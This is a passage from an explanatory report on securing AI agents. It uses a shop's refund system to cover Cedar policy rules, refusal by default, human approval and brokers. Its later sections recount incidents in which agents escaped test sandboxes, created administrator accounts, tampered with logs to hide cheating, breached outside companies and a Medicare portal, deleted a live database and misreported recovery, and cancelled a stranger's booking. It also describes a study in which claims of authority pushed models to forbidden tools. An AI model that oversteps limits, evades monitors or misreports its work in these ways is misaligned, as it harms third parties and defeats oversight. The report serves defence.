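| £60, order 20 days old | Applies | Doesn't apply | Allow |
| £60, order 120 days old | Applies | Applies | Deny |
| £450, order 20 days old | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Deny |
| £60, age of order missing | Applies | Error | Allow |

Refusal by default blocks the third request, even though nobody wrote a rule against £450 refunds. The second fails because a ban overrides any permission, including one that somebody adds later without knowing about the ban. AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe* calls such bans "guardrails", and gives the example of a photo-sharing site that stops a user's friend from seeing a private photo, even if the user has given the friend access by mistake. The order of the rules makes no difference, so staff can add a new rule anywhere in the file.

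In the last row, Cedar permits a refund it should refuse. Cedar can't compare a missing number with 90, so the ban produces an error, and Cedar ignores any rule that produces an error. The permission still applies, so the shop pays. Cedar's designers considered refusing a request whenever a rule fails, but rejected this because an application that worked well with 100 rules could start refusing every request if the 101st had a fault. That worry is reasonable for a photo-sharing site, but for refunds, ignoring the faulty rule means the shop's ban doesn't apply when data is missing.

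The shop can fix this in two ways. The first is to move the age limit into the permission by adding `context.orderAgeDays <= 90` to its conditions. An error then disables the permission instead of the ban, so Cedar returns "deny". This protects only the permissions that include the condition. The second is to change the enforcement point. Cedar's reply lists any rules that failed, so the enforcement point can refuse a request when an "allow" comes with an error. One faulty rule could then stop all refunds, but staff would hear about it within the hour. The shop should do both and also run Cedar's validator, which checks rules for mistakes before they take effect.

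*Cedar* (2024) describes modelling the language in Lean, a system for checking mathematical proofs, and proving important properties of its design. AWS has proved that a ban always overrides a permission and that the engine refuses requests by default. These proofs cover the engine, but they can't establish that the shop wrote the rules it meant to write. Even AWS's examples contain mistakes. One in *Understanding Cedar policies* is meant to allow refunds of "$500 or less", but the rule allows only amounts under $500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500.

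Software can find some of these slips. Hadarean and Tristan give the example of a shop that offers bulk discounts on orders of 50 or more items, except for limited editions. Someone changes the exception so that it covers only limited-edition orders of more than 200. The extra condition makes the rule look stricter, but an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount. AWS's analysis tool compares the old and new rules mathematically and reports that the new ones are more permissive. It can also find a ban so broad that a permission never takes effect. A person still has to judge whether a change was intended.

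Cedar rules have no loops and no memory. This keeps them fast (AWS says typical decisions take under a millisecond), but it means a rule can't total amounts across requests. To cap refunds at £10,000 a day, the shop's enforcement point has to keep the running total and send it to Cedar with each request. AgentCore offers rules that can depend on earlier calls in the same session, but the caller has to generate the session's identifier. The shop should use ordinary code to generate it, because an agent that could pick its own identifier might escape a limit by starting a new session.

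### Old approvals

If a shop reuses earlier decisions to save time, it can approve a request that should now be refused. Suppose the decision point allows a refund on account 1042 at 14:05, and the enforcement point stores the "allow" for 15 minutes instead of checking again. If Helen pays the customer herself at 14:07, a second request from the agent at 14:08 would still succeed, and the customer would get £120 for a £60 coat.

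In the joint guidance's scenario, the attack that reached the billing agents depended on stored approvals like this one. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors recommend checking identity and authorisation at a central decision point for each request. Saltzer and Schroeder accept a stored result only if the system updates it whenever the underlying authority changes, which is often harder than checking again.

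The shop would save almost no time by remembering the answers to earlier checks. At 1.5 milliseconds a check, the middle value in an experiment described below, checking all 100 daily refunds takes about 0.15 seconds. A language model may need several seconds to write a single tool call.

Large organisations have a better reason to keep local copies of the rules, because a distant warehouse or a ship may lose its connection to head office. At a Washington conference in October 2026, Judson Walker of Versa Networks recommended controlling the rules centrally and enforcing them close to the systems they protect (MeriTalk, 2026). Each site then needs its own copy, which can go out of date, so it helps to set a maximum age. If a site refuses every request once its copy is five minutes old, it can keep operating through a four-minute outage, but an agent whose permission has been withdrawn may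 keep working for up to five minutes.

An owner may withdraw permission while a task is under way. Saltzer and Schroeder noted in 1975 that letting the user finish may be unacceptable if the owner has just realised that a file is sensitive, but that cutting the user off at once may cause serious disruption. A refund is short enough that the shop can let the current payment finish and refuse the next. An agent moving a database could be cut off halfway, so the designer should choose safe stopping points beforehand.

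### How certain a permit has to be

Refusing whenever permission is in doubt can look excessive when most requests are honest. Whether it is depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that a request is authorised, L the loss from a wrong permit and B the gain from acting now instead of asking someone first. If the system permits the request, it gains B with probability p and loses L with probability 1 − p, so the expected result is pB − (1 − p)L. Count refusing and asking as zero. Permitting is then better only if

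pB > (1 − p)L, which rearranges to p > L / (L + B).

Suppose a fraudster who gets one £200 refund repeats the trick on nine more accounts before anyone notices, so L is £2,000. Paying now saves a few minutes of staff time and keeps the customer happy, so B is £5. The threshold is 2,000 / 2,005, so p must exceed 0.9975. One wrong permit cancels the gain from 400 correct ones. A system that acted whenever it was 99 per cent sure would lose an average of about £15 per request.

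The threshold falls when a wrong permit costs less. If it costs £20, p need only exceed 0.8. The threshold also falls when refusing does more harm, because B includes any loss caused by the delay. For an agent that orders blood for a hospital, an hour's delay could matter far more than £5, so applying the shop's rule there would be dangerous. The threshold rises with the possible loss, so an action that could lose £1 million for the same £5 gain needs p above 0.999995.

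Asking the model how sure it is and comparing its answer with the threshold is unreliable. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors point out that developers typically train language models to produce text that people rate highly, not to recognise when a question is beyond their knowledge. A model may write "99.9 per cent" because that is how a confident answer reads. A planted instruction can also change the number, since it is part of the model's output.

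Testing wouldn't solve this, because a random sample would measure the error rate only on ordinary requests. The shop could feasibly test about 1,200 random cases, which is twelve days of refunds, and if the model made no mistakes, the shop could be 95 per cent confident that this error rate is below 0.25 per cent. But on wording that a fraudster has refined until it works, the model could be wrong every time with the same stated confidence.

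A model also can't infer authority from the text of a ticket. Whether Helen may refund account 1042, for example, depends on the shop's records. A signed token, a matching rule and an order record can raise p above the threshold because a customer can't produce them by writing persuasively. If any of them is missing, the shop has no sound estimate of p, so refusing by default is sensible.

### An experiment with a filter outside the model

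*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, May 2026) compares telling a model which tools it may use with enforcing the limit in software. Uppala collected 507 tool descriptions modelled on real services such as Stripe and Slack, and sorted them into subject areas such as payments and analytics. He then wrote 200 tasks designed to tempt an agent into using a tool from an area outside its role. These included direct requests for a forbidden action, hints at one, claims of special authority, and harmless requests followed by forbidden ones. The models saw between 71 and 182 tools at a time and had to choose one.

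Each model faced the tasks in three conditions. In one it saw every tool and got no guidance. In another it saw every tool, along with a list of the ones it was allowed to use and an instruction to use no others. In the last, a proxy (a program standing between the agent and the tools) removed the forbidden tools before the model saw the list. The percentages show how often the model chose a forbidden tool:

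| Model | No filter | Instructions only | Outside filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The rates in the first column are less alarming than they look, because the results show that the models were not told to avoid the forbidden tools. Uppala writes in the abstract that they were explicitly told, but this is wrong. A model that doesn't know a tool is forbidden will naturally pick it if it fits the task best.

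The middle column is better evidence of how well instructions work, and the results are still poor. Every model chose forbidden tools in some tasks, and the most capable model was not the one that followed instructions best. Claims of authority worked particularly well on Claude Haiku 4.5. In one task, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer told an analytics agent to override the access controls and pay an urgent $5,000 refund. Without instructions, the model chose the refund tool, and it chose a forbidden tool in 96 per cent of all tasks of this type. With instructions, it still did so in 22 per cent of them.

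These rates probably overstate what would happen in practice. The models had to choose a tool every time, and every task was designed to tempt them. The models were also small or relatively weak, and Uppala tried only one wording of the instructions. But to know how far to trust instructions, an operator would have to repeat the measurement for each new model, and an attacker can try more than once.

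The zeros in the last column follow from the design, as they did when Iyer and Babu hid tools from their models. If a model makes up the name of a forbidden tool or copies one from a planted instruction, the proxy checks the call again before passing it on. The result would be the same for any model if the proxy's code works.

It also depends on Uppala's assumptions that the service issuing the agents' tokens is trustworthy and that the tool registry is accurate. A thief with the service's signing key could issue a token giving the analytics agent a payments role. If someone labels the refund tool "analytics" in the registry, the filter will offer it to the wrong agent. Uppala also excludes cases where an agent passes work to another with broader permissions, as the shop's planning agent does with the refund agent.

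The filter also doesn't look at what a call contains, so it would let through the refund agent's request for £450. AgentCore handles this by hiding only the tools that its rules would always refuse, then checking the amount when a call arrives. The agent may therefore see a tool and still be refused, so hiding tools reduces the number of refusals but doesn't remove the need to handle them.

### After a refusal

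An agent that has been refused should stop the refused action, report it and ask. The joint guidance recommends setting systems up so that agents stop and refer uncertain situations to a person. In practice, agents often do not do this. Li and colleagues saw agents use the shell to make file writes that had been blocked, and Yang and colleagues found that failed calls made models more likely to turn to more powerful tools.

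A second part of Uppala's experiment suggests that even a complete filter doesn't solve this problem. He gave each model 100 requests that its permitted tools couldn't satisfy, this time with the option of calling no tool. With the filter in place, Claude Haiku 4.5 called no tool in 99 per cent of cases and Qwen 2.5 7B in 86 per cent, but Llama 3.1 8B did so in only 29 per cent. In the other 71 per cent, it called a permitted tool that couldn't do the job. None of these calls broke a rule, but a useless call can still have an effect, such as sending a customer a message about the wrong order.

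An agent can refrain from a call without reporting the problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 explicitly refused in only 37 per cent of cases, and the other models did so less often. Some of the remaining replies may have asked for clarification, which would be fine, but others may have given the user an answer that hid the failure. The shop shouldn't depend on the model to report the problem. The enforcement point already has a record of which request it refused and why, and it can send that record directly to Helen.

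The wording of a refusal affects what the agent does next. AgentCore returns an error with a short reason, such as "No policy applies to the request (denied by default)", which indicates that trying again is pointless. Progent goes further and explains its refusals so that the agent can find another way to finish the task. This seems to contradict the rule against seeking another route.

The two can be reconciled by asking what the refusal was meant to prevent. A refund agent that is refused an export of all orders, and then looks up the one order it needs through a permitted tool, has found a narrower way to do its job. But if the shop refuses a £450 refund and the agent pays £150 three times, it has done what the shop refused to allow. A model can't always be trusted to tell these cases apart, so the enforcement point should help. After refusing a payment on an order, it could block all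 further payments on that order by any agent until a member of staff clears it. A fraudster could exploit this by provoking refusals on other people's orders, but that would only delay payments on those orders.

Developers also try to train this restraint into their models. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a public document on how its models should behave, tells them to work within a scope agreed with the user. This scope covers the sub-goals a model may pursue, the side effects it may cause and the points at which it must pause for approval. If the task requires going beyond that scope, the model should ask first. Anthropic's constitution, the equivalent document for its Claude models, published in January 2026, deals more directly with obstacles such as a denied permission. It warns Claude against convincing itself that a safeguard doesn't apply, and says it is better to report honestly that the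 task can't be done. If another agent relays an approval it lacks the authority to give, Claude should treat it only as a report that somebody approved.

The two approaches differ mostly in emphasis. OpenAI's works best when someone has stated the scope explicitly, as the shop has done for refunds. Anthropic's gives more guidance on what to do when the planning agent writes that "Helen has agreed to £450". Both would have the agent check with Helen.

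Neither document guarantees how a model will behave, so the shop still has to keep the limit in its own software.

### When the decision service fails

Under refusal by default, any request that the decision service fails to check is refused. A service that is available 99.9 per cent of the time is down for 0.1 per cent of the 8,760 hours in a year, or about 8.8 hours. If the shop's 100 daily refunds arrive evenly, about 37 refunds a year would have to wait. At £5 each, these delays would cost roughly £180 a year, less than a tenth of the loss from one wrong permit.

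Downtime grows when a request depends on several services. If the identity service, the decision service and the refund service are each available 99.9 per cent of the time and fail independently, all three are working only 99.7 per cent of the time, and refunds stop for about 26 hours a year. Outages would probably also come at bad times, since systems tend to fail when they are busiest.

Two AWS products let customers encrypt the rules with a key they control, but the products behave differently if that key becomes unavailable. AgentCore refuses every request, according to AWS's *Encrypt your AgentCore policy engine with a customer-managed KMS key*. In Verified Permissions, a general authorisation service, decisions "may be stale or inaccurate", according to AWS's *Encrypting Resources in Amazon Verified Permissions*. A website may prefer slightly old decisions to locking out all its users,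 but the shop should prefer AgentCore's behaviour for refunds. A buyer has to read the documentation closely to find out how a product behaves.

Permitting requests during an outage would also give attackers a reason to cause one. SecurityWeek's account of NIST's zero trust guide lists denial of service and tampering with the policy engine among the risks particular to this design. An attacker who overloads the shop's decision service can delay refunds if the shop refuses requests during the outage, but can take the money if it permits them.

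AWS recommends that customers of both products set up "break-glass" procedures so that privileged staff can still get in when the authorisation service can't be reached. The shop could give two managers a sealed emergency account that lets them pay refunds by hand. Using it should alert the owner at once, the access should expire after an hour, and someone should review every payment the next day. The account must not depend on the authorisation service, and the shop can confirm this only by rehearsing an outage.

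Emergency access should be for people only. An agent that had it could use it to get around any refusal, and an attacker who planted an instruction would only have to convince the agent that there was an emergency. The shop can leave its agents idle for an afternoon while the managers deal with the few customers who can't wait.

### How often to ask a person

Sending every uncertain request to a person works only while people read what they approve. Reviewing all 4,100 of the shop's daily tasks at 30 seconds each would take 34 hours a day, which is more than four full-time employees could do. Reviewing only the 100 refunds would take 50 minutes. If a fifth of the refunds were over £100, reviewing only those would take 10 minutes.

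Human review takes time, and it is also hard for reviewers to stay alert when almost every request is legitimate. If one refund in a thousand is fraudulent, someone who reviews 100 a day will see a fraudulent one about every ten days, after approving nearly a thousand legitimate ones. Hadarean and Tristan argue that relying on human approval as the main control gives up much of the benefit of agents and can lead to approval fatigue. AWS has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells an alternative to human approval, but that doesn't affect the calculation above.

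At the October conference, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, said that a human always has to be in the loop. Rudolf Rojas, who leads a security team at the Department of Agriculture, doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support. He preferred to restrict agents' privileges, monitor them continuously and have them report back.

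MeriTalk's report doesn't show how many decisions either man had in mind, and the number matters. A border agency that uses an agent to help decide whom to detain may well need a person involved in every case, because a wrong decision is grave and hard to undo. But reviewing every file that an agent reads would waste staff time. The threshold formula supports this distinction, since asking a person is most worthwhile when L is large compared with B. Rojas's approach also needs a way for staff to intervene when monitoring shows something wrong. Felipe Fernandez of Fortinet Federal told the same audience that the people responsible for an agent need a "kill switch".

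The joint guidance calls for human approval before any high-impact action, and for the system's designers or operators to decide which actions those are. The agent must not make that choice, because a hijacked agent would decide that no approval was needed. In the shop, the enforcement point would hold any refund over £100 until someone approves it, whether or not the agent requested approval.

The approval also has to cover one exact action. If Helen's screen shows only the agent's summary, "routine refund for damaged goods", she is approving the model's description of the payment, which text in a ticket may have influenced. She should see the account, the amount and the order record, and her approval should apply to that payment once and expire within minutes. Otherwise someone could reuse the old approval.

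## Keeping agents away from core systems

The shop's enforcement point refuses a £450 refund because a line in the permission rules sets the limit at £200. An agent that could edit that line could raise the limit first, then make a payment that passes every check. The checks on individual requests therefore work only if the few systems behind them are secure. The shop has to identify those systems and give them stronger protection.

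### Deciding what is core

A system is core if an agent that got into it could widen its own access, erase or falsify the record of what it did, or cause a loss that nobody can undo.

The first question resembles an older idea, the trusted computing base, which Christodorescu and colleagues define as the part of a system that an attacker cannot influence and that the system's security depends on. The third question is broader, because it also covers systems that don't enforce security. The payments ledger, the part of the main database that lists every payment and refund, doesn't control anyone's permissions, but the shop would be in serious trouble without it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors likewise recommend classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility.

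For the shop, the answers are:

| System | Could an agent widen its access? | Could it hide its actions? | Could it cause permanent loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity service | Yes, by issuing itself another identity | Yes, by acting under another name | Yes, through payments made under that name |
| Permission rules | Yes, by adding a rule | Yes, if the rules control who can edit the log | Yes, through the new permissions |
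| Audit log | No | Yes | Yes, because nobody can recreate lost evidence |
| Payments ledger | No | Yes, by deleting a refund from the list | Yes, because the shop would pay that refund again |
| Backups | Yes, if they contain keys | Yes, by deleting old copies of the log | Yes, if the live data is also gone |

The questions apply to read access as well as write access. An agent that can only read the backups can still find a copy of the identity service's signing key and use it to forge certificates. A system can also be core because of what it connects to. The server that distributes software updates to the shop's machines holds no customer data, but whoever controls it can replace the refund agent's code.

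A nervous reviewer could answer yes to everything, and staff would soon start granting exceptions. To prevent this, the reviewer should support each yes by naming a specific action that would do the harm. The ticket summaries fail this test because deleting them would only inconvenience staff for an afternoon, and staff could produce them again from the tickets.

### Separate networks and accounts

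The most dependable way to keep an agent out of a system is to give it no network route to it. The shop can put its agents on their own network, which connects only to the enforcement point, the model they run on and the part of the identity service that issues certificates. Staff register agents and change roles through a different part of that service, on a network for administrators. A hijacked agent that tries to connect to the database gets no reply, even if it has obtained the password.

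The shop should also run its core systems under separate administrative accounts that nobody uses for everyday work. If one administrator's password controls both the agents' machines and the permission rules, an intruder who steals it from one of those machines can change the rules. The joint guidance also recommends putting high-risk agents in separate domains from one another, so that an intruder who takes over the ticket agent doesn't also reach the refund agent.

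Separate networks protect less if a shared service connects them. The shop has three agents and five core systems, so there are 15 direct routes to close. Closing them achieves little if all three agents can use a file server that can reach the database. A reviewer should list every service the agents can reach, then what each of those services can reach.

### Separate test and live data

Developers expect an unfinished agent to make mistakes, so they should test it on a database of invented customers. The test database needs its own keys, which the live systems reject. Then, if a wrong address in a settings file sends a test agent to the live database, the agent gets an error message instead of access.

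Copying the 40,000 real accounts into the test database would be quicker than inventing customers, but it would put real names and addresses where developers have deliberately made access easy. Keeping the test and live databases separate protects live data from errors during development, but not from an agent that the shop has already released.

### A broker for refunds

The refund agent's work depends on the main database, but the agent must not access it directly. It instead uses a broker, a small program that holds the only key to the data and offers a few fixed operations. A broker is an example of the protected subsystem described earlier. Here the broker is the shop's refund service, and the operation it offers the agent is "refund one order".

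With direct access, the agent could send the database any command its account allowed, including one that changes every row in a table. The broker accepts only an order number, an amount and a request number. It has no field for a bank account or card because it always pays the card that the customer used. Before it pays, it makes these checks:

| Check | What it stops |
|---|---|
| The call came through the enforcement point, with a valid token for the account that placed the order | Direct calls, and refunds on somebody else's order |
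| The order exists and the customer paid for it | Refunds on invented or unpaid orders |
| The order record shows that the order is no more than 90 days old | A false date supplied by the model |
| The amount is a whole number of pence above zero | A refund of minus £60, which might charge the customer |
| The amount is within the token's limit | A £200 refund for a £60 coat |
| All refunds on the order, including this one, total no more than the price paid or £200, whichever is lower | A £450 refund split into three of £150 |
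| Today's refunds, including this one, total no more than £10,000 | A flood of plausible requests |
| Any refund over £100 has an unused approval for exactly this payment | Payments that nobody has reviewed |
| The order has no block from an earlier refusal | Another attempt at something the shop refused |

Several of these deliberately repeat checks at the enforcement point, so that a mistake in one program doesn't automatically result in a payment.

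The broker also has to stop two copies of the refund agent from both refunding the same coat when their requests arrive together. It locks the order while it makes the checks, reserves the £60 against the day's total and adds a "pending" line to the ledger. The second request waits for the lock, then fails because the broker finds the pending line.

The broker then sends the payment and adds a "paid" line when the payment company confirms it. If the confirmation gets lost, the agent may well try again. The request number, which the scaffolding generates, lets the broker recognise the repeated request and return the original result. If the payment company never replies, the broker checks the request's status with the company instead of sending the money again.

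The broker's database account should be limited too. It can read orders and add lines to the ledger, but it can't change or delete existing lines. Staff correct a mistake by adding another line. A bug in the broker could still add a false refund, but it couldn't remove the records of real ones.

A broker also makes the rules easier to write. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that it makes no sense to write security policies for browser agents at the level of clicks and keystrokes. A click on one spot on the screen might open a help page today and issue a refund after the next redesign. A request to the broker to "refund one order" keeps its meaning when the page changes, so the shop can set a limit on it.

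The main drawback is that a programmer has to add each new operation. Someone will eventually suggest adding a "run any query" operation to save time, but that operation alone would restore the direct access the broker was built to remove.

### Logs the agent cannot alter

The joint guidance recommends isolating agents in enclaves where they can't write to logs. The shop still needs a record of what its agents do, so the enforcement point and the broker write it. They send each entry to a server that runs under another account and accepts new entries but doesn't allow edits to old ones. The log can also include the agent's own explanation of a refund if it is labeled as the agent's text.

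OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on its agents' intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, offers some evidence for this design. Some of the models involved had tried to erase or tamper with their outputs or message logs so that an automated grader wouldn't notice they had cheated. In the cases OpenAI observed, attempts to falsify the record of tool use never affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. However, OpenAI was reviewing its own systems and could count only the attempts it found.

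A hash chain makes tampering easier to detect. Each entry gets a hash calculated from its own text and the hash before it:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

If someone changes entry 40, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. An intruder with full control of the log server could recalculate all of those hashes, or delete the last hundred entries and leave a shorter chain that looks valid. The shop should therefore copy the latest hash and the number of entries to a separate system every few minutes. A later comparison would reveal either change, but the shop would need a second copy of the log to recover the missing entries.

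Staff sometimes have good reason to delete old entries, for example when privacy law requires it. The guidance says deletion requests should go into quarantine until a person has reviewed and approved them.

### No agent may change permissions

The joint guidance would prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges. The shop should go further and ban every agent from changing any agent's permissions. Otherwise, the planning agent could raise the refund agent's limit, and the refund agent could expand the planning agent's permissions in return.

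The ban also has to cover everything that indirectly determines permissions. An agent that can edit the registry can create a new agent with broader rights. One that can edit the tool list can relabel a dangerous tool as harmless, and one that can replace its own software or standing instructions can change what it will attempt. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an attack on Amp, a coding agent, that let the attacker run arbitrary commands. They class it partly as a failure to protect the trusted base from tampering.

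Agents can still delegate under this ban, because no sub-agent gets more permission than its parent had. The guidance adds that delegations need expiry times and a record of who granted what.

A shop may still want an agent's help with its rules. The agent could draft a rule, and a staff member could read it, run the validator and install it from their own account. If software installs every draft that passes the validator, the agent is in effect changing the rules itself.

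### Two approvals for what cannot be undone

One member of staff approves each refund over £100. A mistake costs the shop at most £200, so a second approver would be excessive. Deleting customer records or changing the account that receives the shop's income could do far more damage. The shop can apply separation of privilege to these actions by requiring approval from two people, neither of whom made the request. The guidance lists system resets, outgoing network connections and the deletion of critical records as actions that a human should approve.

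Suppose the planning agent proposes deleting customers who have bought nothing since 2019. It would work like this:

1. Ordinary software works out what the command would do and freezes its exact text.
2. Two people each see the command and the number of records it would delete. Neither can see whether the other has approved, so neither can simply rely on the other.
3. Both sign the same frozen text from their own accounts. Any change to the text cancels both signatures.
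4. The software waits a day, then runs the command once.

The number of records affected is important because approvers can check it without understanding database commands. If they expect about 3,000 deletions and the screen shows 40,000, they can see that something is wrong.

The shop can also make more actions reversible. If "delete" hides a record for 30 days before removing it permanently, staff can restore a record deleted by mistake during that time. Fewer requests then need two approvals, so approvers are more likely to read them. This doesn't work for money that has left the company or data that someone outside has copied.

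### Backups under other credentials

If the account that can delete the live database can also delete the backups, a single mistake can destroy both. The backup system should fetch its copies with a read-only account, and the live systems should have no credentials for the backup storage. The storage can also block all deletions for a set period, even those by an administrator.

How much the shop could lose depends on how often it makes backups. With 100 refunds spread evenly over the day, a nightly backup could miss up to 100 ledger entries, and an hourly one about four. How long the shop keeps its backups also matters. If an agent has been writing wrong prices for ten days and the shop keeps only seven daily backups, all of them contain the error. A few older monthly backups would at least have correct prices for the older products.

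Restoring a backup is risky. If the shop restores yesterday's ledger, the broker has no record of today's refunds, and customers could claim up to £5,000 a second time. Restoring old permission rules could bring back access that somebody removed this morning. Only people should restore core systems, and they should keep refunds switched off until they have compared the ledger with the payment company's records. They should also rehearse the whole process, because a backup that nobody has restored may not work.

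### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit, whose agent writes and runs code for its users. He reported on X that the agent had deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, even though he had told it not to change anything. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

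No barrier separated test data from live data. The agent was connected to the live database while doing development work. Lemkin had told it to leave things alone, but the model could fail to follow that instruction, and there was no approval step to stop the command. The agent wrongly told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he recovered it.

Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones, make restoring easier and add a planning-only mode for the agent. It is less clear why the model issued the command. The model wrote afterwards that it had panicked, but a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause.

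### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

A year later, OpenAI's agents got through barriers that the company had built and tested. OpenAI was running several models in isolated environments to measure how well they could find and exploit software flaws. These environments were supposed to have no internet access, but the agents could still use an internal service that supplied software packages, and that service could reach the internet.

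The package service was a core system by the test above, because anyone who controlled it could widen their own access. Many workloads shared one credential for it, which allowed agents to start leaving one another messages there in May. They later exploited flaws in the service to reach the internet and obtain administrator rights. After an outage, OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July, removed the shared credential from new workloads and rebuilt the service. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents found another way through the next day.

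The agents then looked for answers to their test questions by using login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online and flaws in Hugging Face's own systems. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of the company's production servers, gained administrator control of one cluster of machines and copied four private code repositories. Agents also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure, although OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

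Network separation failed because of the shared service, and the shared credential let agents in unrelated tests use the same message board. Nothing effectively stopped agents from granting themselves permissions. Responders eventually removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created.

People also missed chances to intervene. An internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. Better logs would have changed little in these cases, because someone already had the information.

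OpenAI removed the package service from these research environments. It now requires high-risk code to run in isolated virtual machines, with two independent layers of network control that the code cannot change. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), staff who receive one of the most serious alerts must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

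OpenAI also says its current monitors, which read the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It had improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident, so the test may overstate how well the monitors work.

People still disagree about how much to blame the barriers and how much to blame the models. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, meaning that the models pursued their tasks in ways nobody intended. In a later test, models attacked infrastructure less than a hundredth as often when they ran with the software and instructions that OpenAI gives its public products. But a company that runs thousands of tests will still see some rare behaviour, and closing a network route works however the model behaves.

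OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to review only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The account of the earlier warnings therefore rests largely on OpenAI's own investigation, and the company says it is still reviewing how its staff responded.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

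OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models were supposed to attack fictional companies inside a closed environment run by a partner, Irregular. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

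Unlike OpenAI's agents, these models had no barrier to defeat. Anthropic and Irregular each believed that the network was closed, and nobody had checked every route out before the tests began. The sentence in the prompt probably made matters worse, because it gave the models a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise. Nobody monitored the tests live, and Anthropic did not find any of the three incidents until late July, though the earliest dates from April.

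The most serious break-in exposed credentials and several hundred rows of a company's production data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that stayed public for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of those systems belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used to gain further access. The third break-in affected one company's internet-facing application. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed anything.

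The three models reacted differently to evidence that their targets were real. The oldest, Claude Opus 4.7, continued its attack. Claude Mythos 5 suspected its target was real but then convinced itself otherwise. A newer research model stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked. Anthropic thinks this may show that newer models behave better, but warns that three uncontrolled incidents can't establish it. The shop doesn't need to settle that question, because two of the three models did not stop.

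Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious records. It promised more continuous monitoring and stricter checks on the companies that build its test environments. It considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That is plausible given the open network, but it is also the more comfortable conclusion for a company that sells the models. When Anthropic published its account, Irregular was still investigating and an outside review by METR was under discussion.

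### The Medicare statistics portal

The fourth incident began in June 2026, when an internal OpenAI agent, running without the safeguards of the company's public models, was researching medical spending in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

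A reporting portal is supposed to act as a broker, with a server that returns only certain statistics when members of the public ask for them. According to OpenAI's email to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the model found a way to make this server carry out other instructions without a password. It read parts of the program's files and settings, listed other files, and created and read back a small test file. This suggests that a broker needs careful testing and should run under an account with few permissions.

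OpenAI's side lacked a barrier too. The agent needed to read public web pages, but nothing effectively limited it to reading them. A gateway between the agent and the internet could have allowed only ordinary page requests to a list of approved sites. However, that list might well have included this portal.

The known damage was small. OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, or deleted anything. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the evidence available at the time showed no broader compromise of the network, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

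Detection took much longer than the break-in. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing old records, but did not tell Services Australia until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. OpenAI emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours. Services Australia confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and by then it had begun repairing and strengthening its systems.

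The accounts only outline how the agent got in and do not explain why the government's own systems did not detect it. Albanese said an investigation would look into that. In November he presented 18 recommendations from a rapid review, including compulsory reporting of AI safety incidents within fixed deadlines, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, which cites the BBC. Faster reporting would have shortened the time others had to exploit the flaw, though the agent had finished with the portal months before.

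## Harm an agent can do with valid permissions

OpenAI's agents had to break through barriers to reach Hugging Face, but an agent can also do harm with permissions it already has. Permission checks usually cover one request at a time, without the reason for it or the requests before it. An agent can therefore pass every check and still do something that nobody would have approved.

### A stranger removed from a waiting list

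The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, which draws on an ABC News report of 10 August 2026, describes an agent that booked gym classes for Andrew, an Australian who works for a company that sells AI products. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, with Anthropic's Claude as the model. It found it could book classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for one class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It replied that it had cancelled the reservation of the person in first place as a test, so he was already third.

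Andrew told the agent to undo this, but it couldn't. The gym's software checked that members booked classes and joined waiting lists only for themselves, but it had no such check on cancellations, so the agent could remove a stranger from the waiting list but not put them back. That person would have to rejoin at the end, and nobody appears to have told them.

The gym's software accepted the cancellation because no rule prohibited it, which doesn't mean the gym had decided to let members cancel each other's reservations. Under refusal by default, the software would have rejected the cancellation unless a rule allowed it.

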